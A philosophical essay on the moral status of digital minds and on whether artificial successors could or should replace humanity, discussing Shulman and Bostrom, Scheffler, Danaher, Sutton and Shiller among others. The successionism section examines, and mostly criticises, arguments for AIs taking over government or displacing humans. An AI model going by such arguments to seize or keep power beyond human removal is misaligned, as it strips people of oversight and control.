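Shulman and Bostrom use the word "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They list nine ways in which digital minds might achieve this, and several don't require exotic technology. For example, if the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as many months of life. Digital minds might also run faster than brains. Shulman and Bostrom think that if one of them experienced a thousand years in one calendar year, we should count all thousand years.

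The argument about pleasure is more speculative. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose every chance to reproduce, while no single meal improves its chances nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, and a designer of artificial people wouldn't have to copy that imbalance.

Shulman and Bostrom also list fast reproduction, but *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* criticises this as a confusion. Fast reproduction would increase the number of digital minds without making any individual better at benefiting from resources. The distinction matters to non-aggregationists, who could resist the claims of a vast number of digital minds that each want a little electricity, but would find it harder to resist the claim of one mind with a thousand years of happiness at stake.

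Whether we should create artificial people is a separate question from what we owe them if they exist. Once they exist, even a strict person-affecting theorist has to count their interests, because our acts can then harm them. Sharing resources with them could be very expensive. For example, if every digital mind had an equal claim to a universal basic income, the payment might have to fall until no human could live on it.

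Shulman and Bostrom recommend a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans get the rest. A simple utilitarian view implies that digital minds should get everything, but for a total utilitarian the compromise is almost as good. Shulman and Bostrom think humans could also do more than 90 per cent as well as if they kept everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer.

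The reasons to *create* artificial people depend on the same dispute as the reasons to have more human descendants. On the total view, a future without happy artificial lives might lose most of its possible value, but on the simple person-affecting view, we have no reason to create them. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that we have reason not to create beings with more moral status and power than us, because their claims could take precedence over ours.

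People on both sides can agree that creating artificial people with miserable lives would be wrong. *From cacophony to hierarchy* describes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's proposal for avoiding this. He identifies four conditions that a system must meet before it can suffer, including the capacity for conscious experience. If designers could reliably leave out any one of them, no machine would suffer.

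A person can oppose making any artificial people and still think it would be deeply wrong to mistreat any that exist. Similarly, a couple may have good reasons not to have a child, but those reasons wouldn't justify neglecting a child they had anyway.

### Whether and when such minds will exist

The largest set of forecasts comes from Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*. In early 2025 they surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, including philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters. They asked about computer systems that have subjective experience and at least roughly as much capacity for welfare as a typical human being. The median participant thought it 90 per cent likely that such minds are possible in principle and 73 per cent likely that somebody will create one. The median probabilities for particular dates were:

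| By the end of | Probability that a digital mind exists |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

Some participants gave lower figures because they thought a catastrophe might stop anyone from building digital minds, not because the task was too hard. For 2040, the median was about 50 per cent among both specialists in digital minds and AI experts, 35 per cent among philosophers and other academics, and 15 per cent among forecasters, of whom there were only seven. Caviola and Saad warn that people who find digital minds likely or important were probably more willing to take part.

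Other surveys make these figures seem less unusual. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) covers a larger and more representative sample of AI researchers, along with members of the American public. According to Caviola and Saad, both groups gave a median date of 2050 for a 50 per cent chance of AI with subjective experience. In a poll of philosophers, 39 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI could be conscious, and 27 per cent rejected it or leaned against it.

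Caviola and Saad then asked participants to suppose that the first digital mind was an AI system built by 2040, and to estimate how long it would take digital minds together to have as much capacity for welfare as a given number of humans. The median answers were five years for a billion humans and ten years for a trillion. Growth could be this fast because much of the necessary hardware would already exist and digital minds are easy to copy. But a few participants expected growth to take centuries, so the mean answer for a trillion was almost 500 years, even excluding those who said it would never happen. Participants disagreed about whether these lives would be good or bad overall, though they leaned slightly towards good.

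Since then, researchers have tried to estimate how likely it is that present systems are conscious. *Digital Consciousness Model Results and Key Takeaways* (arvomm, Clatterbuck and colleagues, 2026) describes its model as a first attempt to weigh the evidence systematically and express the result as a probability. Will and colleagues report that the model gives AI systems from 2024 about an 8 per cent probability of being conscious. Behaviour is poor evidence here, because a system that has learned from human writing can talk about its feelings whether or not it has any. Chalmers thinks no available test can settle the matter.

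### Multiplying by the chance of status

One response to this uncertainty is to discount a being's interests by the chance that it has any. Suppose a policy will determine whether 10^12 artificial beings have lives worth living or no such lives. There is a 10 per cent chance that they have moral status, and if they do, each has half as much welfare at stake as a human being. The expected stakes are

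10^12 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 × 10^10,

or as much welfare as fifty billion human lives contain. That is about six times the number of people alive today.

The 10 per cent is hard to justify. The Digital Consciousness Model combines several approaches to consciousness, so its results depend on the weight given to each and on the researchers' starting probability. One commenter, discussing *If AIs are conscious, then they likely deserve moral consideration*, worries that such starting probabilities are often arbitrary. Yet a much lower probability hardly helps a sceptic, because even at 0.1 per cent the policy is still worth 500 million lives. Harris and Anthis point out that even a small likelihood raises an important moral question when the possible numbers are astronomical. They may be right, but we should be wary of a method in which the size of a population can make up for almost any lack of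 evidence that its members are conscious.

The calculation also leaves out how the risk is distributed. If the beings are all of the same kind, probably either all of them have moral status or none do, so a 10 per cent chance that they have it leaves a 90 per cent chance that the policy benefits nobody. That alone doesn't justify doing nothing, since we wouldn't ignore a burning house because there was only one chance in ten that someone was inside. But if the same money would certainly save a billion living people, many impartial people would refuse to spend it on the machines, even though doing so would have fifty times the expected value.

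The figure of half a human's welfare is another guess. Some of Caviola and Saad's participants questioned whether we can compare welfare between such different kinds of beings, or add it up at all. The 10 per cent also combines doubt about whether the machines feel anything, which evidence might reduce, with doubt about whether they need to feel anything in order to matter. Competing theories on the second question have no common unit of measurement. If Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right about Ledger, we owe it a fair hearing, which we can't express as a fraction of a human life.

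The number of beings may be the least certain of these figures. If the trillion beings are actually a trillion conversations with a thousand models, and each model is a single subject with half as much welfare at stake as a human being, the expected value falls from fifty billion lives to fifty.

Someone who distrusts these sums can still take simple precautions. The start-up Eon Systems announced in 2026 that it had emulated a fruit fly's brain and connected it to a simulated body, though critics deny that this is a true emulation. According to Will and colleagues, its chief executive said that the company keeps each run as short as possible, partly out of caution about what the fly might be experiencing. Short runs make sense if the danger is that the fly suffers, but if being switched off is itself bad for the fly, many short runs could be worse than a single long one.

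## Whether attachment to humanity extends to artificial successors

On the impartial view, the origin of an artificial person makes no difference, as long as its life can go well or badly for it. But attachments usually depend on origins. A woman who treasures her grandmother's ring won't be content with an equally pretty one from a shop. So people who love humanity might not extend that love to artificial people, even if they agree that artificial people matter.

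Scheffler raises a version of this problem in a footnote about a new species of nonhuman persons. He doubts that their existence would seem as good to us as human survival, partly because they probably wouldn't give us a "personalized relation to the future".

### At home in the future

Most people would rather not outlive everyone they love, because they don't want the grief and don't want their friends to die young. Scheffler thinks they also want their death to interrupt friendships that are still going on, because they can then imagine the later world by imagining that they resume those friendships. A woman who plays cards with the same three friends every Thursday can picture the game on the Thursday after her funeral. She knows she won't be there, but the future she pictures has a place in it that she can recognise as hers.

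People can also have this relation to the future through groups. A member of a nation or a church may never have met most of the other members, and no one in it may remember her in two hundred years. She can still think that she would be socially at home if she could somehow come back. Scheffler says that the comfort she takes in this thought doesn't rest on a false belief that she will survive, so he sees no clear basis for calling it irrational. Children can also give people a personalized relation to the future, but he deliberately doesn't centre his argument on them, because childless people want such a relation too and can get it through friends and communities.

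If biological descent isn't necessary, a robot that had played cards with the woman for ten years might provide the relation as well as her human friends do. Scheffler's new species emerges suddenly and shares no past with us, so unsurprisingly we would have no place in its world. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* discusses how far successors could depart from humanity and still console us, and notes that his caregiver robots don't suffice either. But Scheffler introduces those robots only to keep the last generation comfortable, and he doesn't describe them as persons, let alone friends. Neither example is much evidence about artificial people who grew up among us.

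A personalized relation also fades with time. The card player would be lost in 12,000 AD, whoever was living then. If this relation were all we would miss, we should mind the replacement of human beings only if it happened in the next few centuries. Yet Scheffler says it matters to us that human beings survive, even though their values and cultures will change in ways we can't foresee and wouldn't always welcome. So he must also be relying on something else, perhaps something like Bennett's preference for descendants of his own species.

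### Danaher's case for artificial offspring

Danaher (2018), in *Why We Should Create Artificial Offspring*, accepts most of Scheffler's account but thinks that our successors needn't be human. By artificial offspring he means beings that we construct, who perceive the world and value things much as we do but are less frail. His models are Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*, and Lal, the daughter whom Data builds. His argument has five steps:

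1. The collective afterlife is an important source of meaning in our lives.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to support what gives our lives value and meaning.
3. So we have reason to pursue projects that make a collective afterlife more likely.
4. Creating artificial offspring is more likely to ensure a collective afterlife that sustains meaning than having biological offspring is.
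5. So we have reason to pursue the creation of artificial offspring.

Danaher describes the reason in the second step as prudential. He accepts that what happens to later generations matters, but his argument relies only on how their existence affects *us*. He doesn't claim that anyone has an overall obligation to create them, or that people should stop having children.

To make the argument work, he changes the definition of the collective afterlife from the continued life of other human beings to the continued existence of "human-like beings", here or elsewhere in the universe, in conditions roughly like ours. He had made this change in an earlier post for IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology, where he acknowledged that it was his own addition.

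The fourth step depends on artificial offspring being more robust than biological ones. Our biological descendants will need food, water, oxygen and many other species, and they won't live long enough to travel between stars. The sun will eventually destroy the Earth, and artificial offspring would find it easier to leave. They could also work without tiring and be less easily distracted. Danaher doesn't want them to be much cleverer than we are, in case they lose interest in our projects. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments people give about AI risk, attributes to four speakers the similar view that AI could carry life from Earth to places that fragile human beings can't reach.

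Danaher sees moral advantages in artificial offspring too. No woman would have to carry an artificial child, and the child wouldn't inherit diseases. Designers might replace pain with a warning system that doesn't hurt. The philosopher David Benatar thinks coming into existence is always a harm, partly because human lives contain so much cold, hunger and pain. Danaher doesn't endorse this view, but he thinks artificial offspring would be a sensible hedge in case it is true.

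Danaher's argument faces a difficulty because it depends on beings who are enough like us to share our projects but different enough to survive what would kill us. A cure for cancer is one of Scheffler's main examples, and beings without cells would have no use for it, or for midwifery and most cookery. Danaher considers a related objection, that our values depend on having bodies like ours, and replies that pursuing knowledge, making art and relieving suffering don't require a susceptibility to disease. This reply may satisfy an astronomer, but it doesn't help a cancer researcher, whose project does depend on that susceptibility. A bridge engineer's work could still matter, because Danaher expects that accidents could destroy artificial offspring.

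The fourth step also claims more than he needs. Suppose human beings have an 80 per cent chance of lasting another ten thousand years, and artificial offspring would have only a 60 per cent chance. If the two chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them lasts is

1 − (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.92.

So artificial offspring could be worth having as a backup even if they were *less* likely to last than we are. The figures are invented, and our chances of survival and theirs wouldn't be independent if creating them endangered us. More importantly, the extra 12 percentage points matter as much as Danaher wants only if artificial offspring surviving without us would contribute as much to our lives as human survival does.

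### Separating human beings from human culture

Danaher rejects as implausible the suggestion that later people must belong to our species, and says that Scheffler's thought experiments don't support it. He thinks our lives keep their meaning as long as later beings live roughly as we do, have similar values and are willing to build on our knowledge and traditions.

The thought experiments don't support that either. In an infertile world, human beings and human culture disappear together, so we can't tell from our horror which of the two we would miss. Danaher's reconstruction of the argument in the IEET post obscures this problem with the premise that our reactions to Scheffler's cases suggest that we need *human-like* beings to survive. Those cases contain no human-like beings who aren't human, so our reactions to them can't show whether such beings would be enough.

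In the later article, Danaher offers a case that does include artificial successors. Suppose the next generation will consist entirely of beings like Data, and a meteor or a computer virus will wipe them all out thirty days after you die. He expects you to feel much the same despair as in the original asteroid case. Perhaps you would, but this case has the same flaw that led Scheffler to replace the asteroid with infertility. Many persons will die at once, which should appal anyone who thinks they are persons, whether or not he sees them as successors.

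A better test would start from the infertile world and add artificial people who will live on after the last human being dies. If the despair almost vanished, we would mind infertility mainly for the loss of successors who live as we do. If it hardly changed, we would have reason to think we wanted human beings in particular.

*Is It Future Generations That Are Important?* comes closer to such a test by varying humanity and culture separately. The people abducted from Kathmandu survive without our culture, and only beneficence and perhaps love still give us reasons to care about them. Crocker adds that we might want to send them care packages, even though the aliens would remove anything cultural and we would never hear how the packages were received.

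In Crocker's other case, human culture outlives human beings. When the youngest people in an infertile world are in their seventies, some aliens crash-land on Earth. They had little to read on their journey and don't expect to see their own kind again, so they learn everything they can about human culture. Soon they are debating with the old people whether Hamlet was really mad, and one of them helps a man add to his collection of beer bottle caps. Crocker thinks the last human beings might still regret the end of their species, but less than if their culture were going to die out too.

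If most people would react as he predicts, culture accounts for much of what we want to preserve. But the aliens also keep Bob company. He will die with a friend who knows his collection and might look after it, which is the sort of personalized relation that Scheffler describes. If the aliens instead landed a century after the last human death and learned about us from libraries, as much of the culture might survive, but this seems much less comforting.

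*Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory* (2022) goes much further than Crocker. It proposes an AI that would store all the information people have recorded and go on improving the arts and sciences after us. On this view, losing our species would then be trivial: "Humanity is merely the bathwater; our progress is the baby." But the paper also recommends the AI partly because a superintelligence could easily clone us, so that humankind would never be doomed. This would hardly count as an advantage if losing human beings were trivial.

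### Heirs without experience

Crocker says that our attitude to a machine that carried on our culture would depend almost entirely on whether we thought artificial consciousness was possible. But some people who want artificial heirs do not require them to be conscious.

In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) imagine that the Earth becomes uninhabitable for all carbon-based life. They propose to prepare for this by creating silicon successors. Designers would instruct an AI system so that it had the behavioural dispositions typical of humans and as much knowledge as possible. Lavazza and Vilaça prefer this to uploading people's minds, which they expect to be difficult.

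Lavazza and Vilaça regard human extinction as a tragedy and propose creating artificial heirs only in case it happens. Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, compares their proposal to an insurance policy. Earlier writers such as Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky had instead suggested that replacing human beings with machines could be good.

Erler worries that the effort would be better spent preventing extinction, though he concedes that it may be irresponsible to have no plan for the worst case. He also doubts that the policy would cover extinction caused by a rogue superintelligence, which might interfere with the heirs. Lavazza and Vilaça had suggested that a network of heirs, if ready in time, might counteract the superintelligence. Erler answers that somebody would then already have built a friendly AI powerful enough to stop it, and that the same AI should be able to save human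 beings.

His main question is how valuable a world of such heirs would be. Lavazza and Vilaça seem to allow that the heirs could be psychologically continuous with us without being conscious. Psychological continuity is a chain of overlapping memories, beliefs, desires and other mental states, and some philosophers think it makes someone the same person over time. If we can define those states by what they do, without reference to how they feel, a machine without experience could have them. It could remember your childhood and carry out your plans. On this theory it might even be you, in which case you would have survived human extinction.

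Erler finds the idea coherent but not very attractive. He expects that few of us would want extra years of life in something like a sleepwalker's condition, even if we spent them becoming brilliant pianists or finishing a book that nobody would ever consciously read. He then imagines a world full of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, that keep advancing science and culture without any conscious being noticing. He doubts that such a world would have much value.

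The sleepwalker example shows at most that an unconscious life isn't worth much to the one who lives it. Someone attached to a piece of work might still want a sleepwalker to finish it. A dying composer, for example, could want her quartet completed, no matter who did it, though presumably she also hopes that somebody will hear it. The world of AlphaZeros is a better example than the sleepwalker because it has no listeners.

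In *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça reply that the heirs they propose would still be worth creating, to preserve remnants of human values in our absence. They add that they don't want to hasten our extinction on the ground that we are imperfect. Mogensen's work on moral status offers their view some indirect support. According to Qureshi and Wiblin, he argues in an interview recorded with 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that consciousness may be neither necessary nor sufficient for moral consideration. If so, heirs without feelings might matter for their own sake. But moral status wouldn't make them a continuation of anything we love, just as it doesn't make a stranger part of our family.

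Erler accepts that our reasons would be much stronger if the heirs were conscious. Danaher also thinks that sentience is probably valuable in later generations, but he isn't very worried about whether artificial offspring would have it. He argues that we never observe anyone else's experience and can only infer it from behaviour and by analogy with ourselves. If artificial offspring behave as though they feel things, he thinks we should worry no more that they lack experience than that all future human beings will be philosophical zombies, beings that behave as we do but experience nothing.

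This reply is too quick, because our analogy with other human beings rests on more than behaviour. They also have brains like ours that developed in the same way. The reply also fits badly with Danaher's preferred version of the collective afterlife thesis, on which the meaning of our lives depends on the later beings who will actually exist, not just on our belief in them. If feeling matters and the robots have none, people who take comfort in them are as mistaken as the engineer would be if she took the drug.

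### Four reasons and four successors

Scheffler's four reasons don't all apply to the same artificial successors. Suppose that no biological human beings remain, and that one of these comes after us:

- emulations of particular human brains
- robots that grew up in human households
- sentient machines with alien values, which care only about patterns in radio noise
- machines that keep up our bridges, museums and choirs but feel nothing

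The emulations and the household robots are conscious too. The table gives the extent to which each reason supports wanting such successors.

| Reason | Emulated humans | Machines raised in human culture | Sentient machines with alien values | Unfeeling keepers of our culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | Applies to most projects | Applies to many projects | Hardly applies | Contested |
| Love | Contested | Contested | Hardly applies | Hardly applies |
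| Valuation | Applies | Applies | Hardly applies | Contested |
| Reciprocity | Applies | Applies | Contested | Hardly applies |

Whether we could love an emulated humanity as our own depends partly on whether it is humanity. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) leaves open whether humanity would be extinct if only emulations remained. Bennett wanted there to be *animals* descended from his species, and software isn't an animal. On Wallace's richer idea of humanity, which includes the meanings it has sustained, emulations look much more like members, because they remember taking part. They would also do very well by Scheffler's standard of a personalized relation, since an emulation of the card player's friend could be sorry that the player was gone and tell stories about her.

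An emulated world might lack new people. If the same ten thousand minds went on forever and copied themselves when they needed help, nobody would grow up in that world. Scheffler cares about a succession of generations, so he might not see a group of immortal survivors as the continuation of humanity. That future could still be wonderful for the survivors. Erler calls it a benign form of extinction if the species disappears but its members live on in another form. A person who expects to be one of them would have a simpler, prudential reason to want this future, which is that she will be alive in it.

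Robots that grew up in human households are most like adopted children. An adopted daughter belongs to the family and can carry on its name and traditions. If humanity is like a family, people can bring newcomers into it by raising them, and the retired bus driver's love might cover robots too. If humanity is more like a breed of horse, membership depends on ancestry, and upbringing makes no difference. A family can adopt only while it has living members, so robots that had lived beside human beings for three hundred years would be much better candidates than robots first switched on after humans had died out.

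Many people alive now may find it impossible to feel this way about robots, though their descendants might find it easy after living alongside robots for a few generations. On Scheffler's account, reasons of love depend on what people are attached to, so the two groups could have different reasons concerning the same future. Even if robots had equal moral status, people might not feel attached to them, because we can respect someone as an equal without thinking of her as one of us.

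On Scheffler's view, valuing involves emotions, so unfeeling machines can't value our culture, however carefully they maintain it. Crocker says it is a shame the Colossus of Rhodes didn't last longer, and that it will be a greater shame when nobody is left to read *Hamlet*. Machines could look after a statue. They could also store *Hamlet*, stage it and produce essays about it, but it isn't clear that they would be reading it in the sense he cares about. The alto wants choirs to exist because singing is worth doing and worth hearing, and neither seems true when unfeeling machines sing in an empty church.

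Similarly, only some self-interested reasons to care about the future would still apply if our successors were machines without experience. An engineer's bracing would still hold up bridges, but it would save no lives because nobody would be on them. A mathematician who has spent thirty years on a conjecture may fare better than the engineer, because a machine can prove the conjecture whether or not it feels anything. That is enough if she only wants the problem solved. If she hoped that someone would *understand* the proof, she has to decide whether understanding requires experience.

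Sentient machines with alien values are nearly the opposite case. An impartial person has as much reason to care about their welfare as about anyone's, but Scheffler's reasons of interest, love and valuation hardly apply to them. Danaher would exclude them too, because he requires artificial offspring to share something like our framework of values. It is less certain whether reciprocity applies. The machines depend on us to make them and leave them a planet, but it is hard to see how the value of our activities could depend on beings who would find all those activities boring.

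*Eigenism* (2026), which proposes an ethics for a future that humans share with AI, suggests that we might also depend on such successors to preserve or restore their predecessors' minds. It argues that they would have a reason to do so even if they held all the power. A capable successor will know that it may itself become outdated or suffer a catastrophe, and then need help from whoever comes next. By looking after its predecessors, it strengthens a norm that may later protect it.

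An argument like this can apply to a successor that doesn't enjoy our music, but only if the successor expects to be weak one day and expects those who are then strong to follow its example. A machine confident of staying in charge forever would have no such reason to follow the norm. The norm would also protect us only if the machines counted us among their predecessors, and they might see us as we see the fish we evolved from.

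### Making people to give our lives meaning

Danaher's reason for creating artificial offspring is that they would make *our* lives more meaningful. One objection is that we would be using them. Kant thought it wrong to treat a person *merely* as a means. You don't wrong a plumber by using him to mend a pipe if he has agreed to do it and you treat him decently. But artificial offspring couldn't agree to being created, and we would have made them for a purpose of our own.

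Danaher discusses a related worry, that people would see artificial offspring as products and treat them as inferior servants. He replies that many parents already plan carefully for children, at great expense and sometimes with crude genetic selection, and that these children haven't become an inferior class. He adds that our moral status should depend on what we are like, not on how we came to exist. This is a good answer to the worry about status, but someone with full moral status can still have a complaint about what her makers wanted her for.

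Parents often have mixed motives for having children too. A couple who run a farm might have a third child partly because neither of the older two wants the farm. Others hope for company in old age, or for a life that feels less empty. Few people think such parents have wronged their children, provided they love them for their own sake once they are born. On the person-affecting view, it is hard to see what a purer motive could be, since before a child exists there is nobody for whose sake her parents could create her. If mixed motives were enough to make creating artificial people wrong, many parents' decisions to have children would be wrong too.

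The objection applies to more than prudential reasons. The alto wants new singers for the sake of choral music, so this reason, like Danaher's, is not concern for the singers themselves. The bus driver wants new people because he loves humanity. Neither wants to exploit anyone, and both could be kind to the new people.

The comparison with parents is less reassuring if artificial offspring begin life as adults, as Danaher says they could. Parents who wanted an heir for the farm usually come to care more about the child than the farm after a few years of raising the child. Danaher also says that a bond between artificial offspring and their makers might be an advantage but perhaps not a requirement. Without that bond or something like it, the makers might never add a better motive to their original one.

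Human children don't always continue their parents' projects, and a farmer's daughter can become a dentist. Danaher's case for artificial offspring depends on their being more reliable than human children at continuing the projects we care about, because they would have stronger wills and fewer distractions. Fixing their commitments more firmly would make our projects more secure, but it would leave the offspring less free to decide that the projects aren't worth continuing. If after two generations they gave up physics to grow roses, makers who had thought of them as children might be disappointed but would have to let them do it. If the makers had built in a way to send the offspring back to the laboratory, it would be hard to deny that the makers had created people merely as a means.

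## Whether artificial successors may replace human beings

Parents who want an heir for the farm don't expect to die to make room for one. Some people who work on AI, though, think that human beings should eventually make way for artificial successors. Their critics call them successionists. The two sides often argue past each other, because artificial people could come after us in at least four ways:

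- They live beside human beings, who go on having children.
- Human beings die out for some other reason, such as a pandemic, and artificial people carry on without them.
- People gradually stop having children, and artificial people take their place.
- Somebody kills, sterilises or displaces human beings against their will.

Nearly every view condemns replacing people by force. A landlord who poisons his tenants can't justify it by saying that the next family in the flat is happier, because the tenants had a right to stay alive. A person-affecting theorist would say that nothing offsets the deaths, since the new people would have lost nothing by never existing. Only a total utilitarian who recognises no rights would have to compare the total welfare with and without the replacement before judging it, and she would need to be very sure of her answer, because nobody could undo the result.

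Few people object to artificial people outliving us through no fault of their own, and living side by side mostly raises questions about how to share. People disagree more seriously about whether human beings should give up their descendants' place to something better.

A related dispute is about who should govern. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Against Against Handover*, uses "true successionism" only for the view that AIs should take over and kill human beings or override their interests, which he thinks would be very bad. He finds "handoverism" plausible. On that view, people should put human interests first, but AIs in control might serve those interests well. He regards the state as a provider of services, and thinks we should let robots collect rubbish if they do it better than people. He sees no reason to treat legislators differently. He also thinks human control may become more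 dangerous. A would-be tyrant now needs workers and soldiers to cooperate, but once machines do both jobs, whoever commands the machines could rule without anyone else's consent.

A town can sack its rubbish contractor, though. If people could not remove the AIs governing them, human survival would depend on the AIs' continued goodwill, because people couldn't resist a later decision to phase humans out. Handing over power in this way would remove one of the main safeguards against replacement, even though it isn't itself replacement.

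### The case for making way

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children". He expected them to inherit our culture rather than our genes, and to outgrow us as children outgrow their parents.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks AIs can literally be our descendants. He argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, but indulge even those descendants who differ from them. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, things have descendants when they cause similar things to exist later, which tend to do the same in turn. DNA is only one way to do this. A novelist whose book leads other people to write similar novels has descendants in this sense, as does someone who kicks a pebble into other pebbles, though that lineage ends when the pebbles stop rolling. Hanson thinks advanced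 AIs will be especially worthy descendants because they are inheriting nearly everything about our culture that they can.

One reader objected that people rarely give descendants moral weight just for being descendants, and are instead attached to particular people and to humanity. Hanson's standards also count against replacement, since he thinks the descendants most worth indulging include those who do the least harm to other descendants. Our great-grandchildren will be our descendants too, by culture as well as by DNA, so machines that crowded them out would do badly by that standard.

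Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, thinks succession is inevitable. He gave this argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people don't agree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
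4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.
5. So power will pass to AIs or to augmented humans.

This conclusion would be true even if our own grandchildren, with improved brains, ended up in charge. And predicting that an outcome is inevitable doesn't give us a reason to welcome it, since everybody's death is inevitable too.

Sutton has a separate reason for welcoming succession, based on "the point of view of the universe", a phrase Sidgwick also used. In Sutton's account, dust formed stars, stars made planets, and life arose on planets. Living things copy themselves without understanding how their own intelligence works, whereas designed minds could understand and redesign themselves. Sutton thinks we should be proud to begin this new stage. In a February talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) recommended "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".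 In an earlier interview for Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he said that the light of humanity "can go on without meat humans". Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited scientists, answered that people like Sutton want to play dice with humanity's future, and that this should be a crime.

Sutton told Patel that we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring or as something alien. Patel replied that kinship wouldn't be enough, since nobody would happily leave the future to the Nazis just because they were human. He thought we should try to give AIs good values, as we do with children, even if we can't plan their lives. Sutton wondered whether there are any values that everyone shares, but he agreed that change should be voluntary. That is hard to reconcile with the first step of his argument, because if humanity has no common point of view and nobody to speak for it,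 nobody can volunteer on its behalf.

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella wants AI developers to aim for a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and wise that we would gladly let it decide the future of life instead of us. His interview series on the subject includes *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, a conversation with the British cosmologist Martin Rees, who sees humanity as a stepping stone to a new form of intelligence. The condition in that title at least rules out successors that feel nothing. But human beings are conscious too, so consciousness can't explain why we should step aside for them.

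The philosopher Derek Shiller offers a more careful argument. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. If we can make the world much better for future generations at a fairly small cost to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do so.
2. We may before long be able to create artificial creatures with whatever physical and psychological traits we choose.
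3. With the planet's resources, those creatures could have better lives than our human successors would.
4. So we should engineer our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

Suppose the Earth can support either ten billion human beings with a welfare of 80 each or ten billion artificial people with a welfare of 100 each. Replacing everyone raises the total from 800 billion to 1,000 billion. But if one billion human beings stay and nine billion artificial people join them, the total is

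(1 billion × 80) + (9 billion × 100) = 980 billion,

which is nine-tenths of the improvement. However happy the artificial people are, leaving a tenth of the planet to human beings can never cost more than a tenth of what full replacement would achieve. A strict total utilitarian will still prefer 1,000 to 980, but if she gives even modest weight to anything besides total welfare, such as what living people want for their families, she may well prefer to share.

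She also has to consider whether the artificial people would feel anything. If she is 80 per cent sure that they would, the expected welfare of an artificial life is 80, the same as for a human life. If she is any less sure, she should want the planet to stay human. Her doubts would matter less if the artificial people would be much happier. If each would have a welfare of 8,000, any chance above 1 per cent that they feel something would make their expected welfare higher than that of humans, though few people would remove every human being on so small a chance.

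Shiller's argument also depends on replacement doing little harm to living people. It might do little harm if Danaher is right that artificial successors could support the meaning of our lives as well as human ones do. If he is wrong, the last human generation might despair, as Scheffler predicts. The retired bus driver would lose what he loves, even if he had a comfortable old age.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit suggests that people who build AI while fearing where it may lead can be drawn to successionism because they want a story in which they are heroes on the right side of history and the future will be good. He thinks most of them settle for a milder story, such as that it is better if the good guys get there first. He may be right about the psychology, but that doesn't show that successionism is false.

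### The charge of prejudice

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls for a new humanism to oppose the successionists, and quotes the former congressman Brad Carson, who wants AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing". That hope is sensible for software that feels nothing, but an artificial person wouldn't be a tool, and insisting on treating her as one because she isn't human would invite comparison with racism.

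In the 1970s the philosopher Peter Singer popularised the word "speciesism" for a bias towards the interests of one's own species. He was defending animals, and many of his opponents replied that human beings are special because they can reason, talk and tell right from wrong. That reply gives no reason to favour human beings over artificial people who can do all of these things equally well. If a robot and a human child would have equally good lives, a successionist can ask what reason there is to prefer the child, apart from what she is made of or who her ancestors were.

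The English philosopher Bernard Williams defended the preference in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published posthumously in 2006. He thought the universe had no point of view from which human beings could matter more than other creatures. But human beings matter to *us*, he argued, and our judgments about importance have to start from there. If he is right, Sutton can't ask us to set our humanity aside and look at succession as the universe does.

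Williams also thought that favouring human beings differs from racism. Racists seldom give skin colour itself as their reason. When challenged, they usually claim, falsely, that the people they despise are stupid or dishonest. But people openly give "she's a human being" as a reason for helping someone, and it doesn't stand in for a claim about her abilities.

He then imagined aliens who are benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted. They know our history and conclude that things will never go well in this part of the universe until they remove us. If a human philosopher argued that we should go along with this, Williams thought the right response would be to ask, "Which side are you on?"

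Singer replied that people ask that question in wars and ethnic conflicts to make any doubt look like treason. Asking it doesn't show which loyalties are justified, because people on the wrong side ask it too. Being open about a loyalty isn't much of a defence either, since a racist who admitted that skin colour was his only reason would still be racist, even if he was more honest than most.

Much of the force of Williams's story also comes from the aliens' plan to get rid of people who want to stay. Anyone may resist that, whatever their species. Suppose the aliens instead ask us to have no more children, and promise to fill the planet with happier beings once the last of us has died. It would still be reasonable to refuse, but "Which side are you on?" is no longer an obvious answer, since nobody is attacking anybody. The justification for refusing would have to be something other than self-defence.

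Partiality may give us a reason to prefer human successors to artificial ones. Just as Mogensen can care more about his wife without ranking her above other people, someone can want human beings to inherit the Earth while accepting that artificial people would have exactly the same moral status. A mother would refuse to exchange her son for a cleverer and kinder boy, and she doesn't have to show that her son is better.

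This defence works best for decisions about whom to create. A couple who want a child of their own, even though a child from a donor embryo would probably be healthier, aren't insulting the donor. People who choose to have human children instead of building artificial ones don't deprive any existing robot of anything. On the total view, their choice may still result in much less welfare, but that objection is different from a charge of prejudice.

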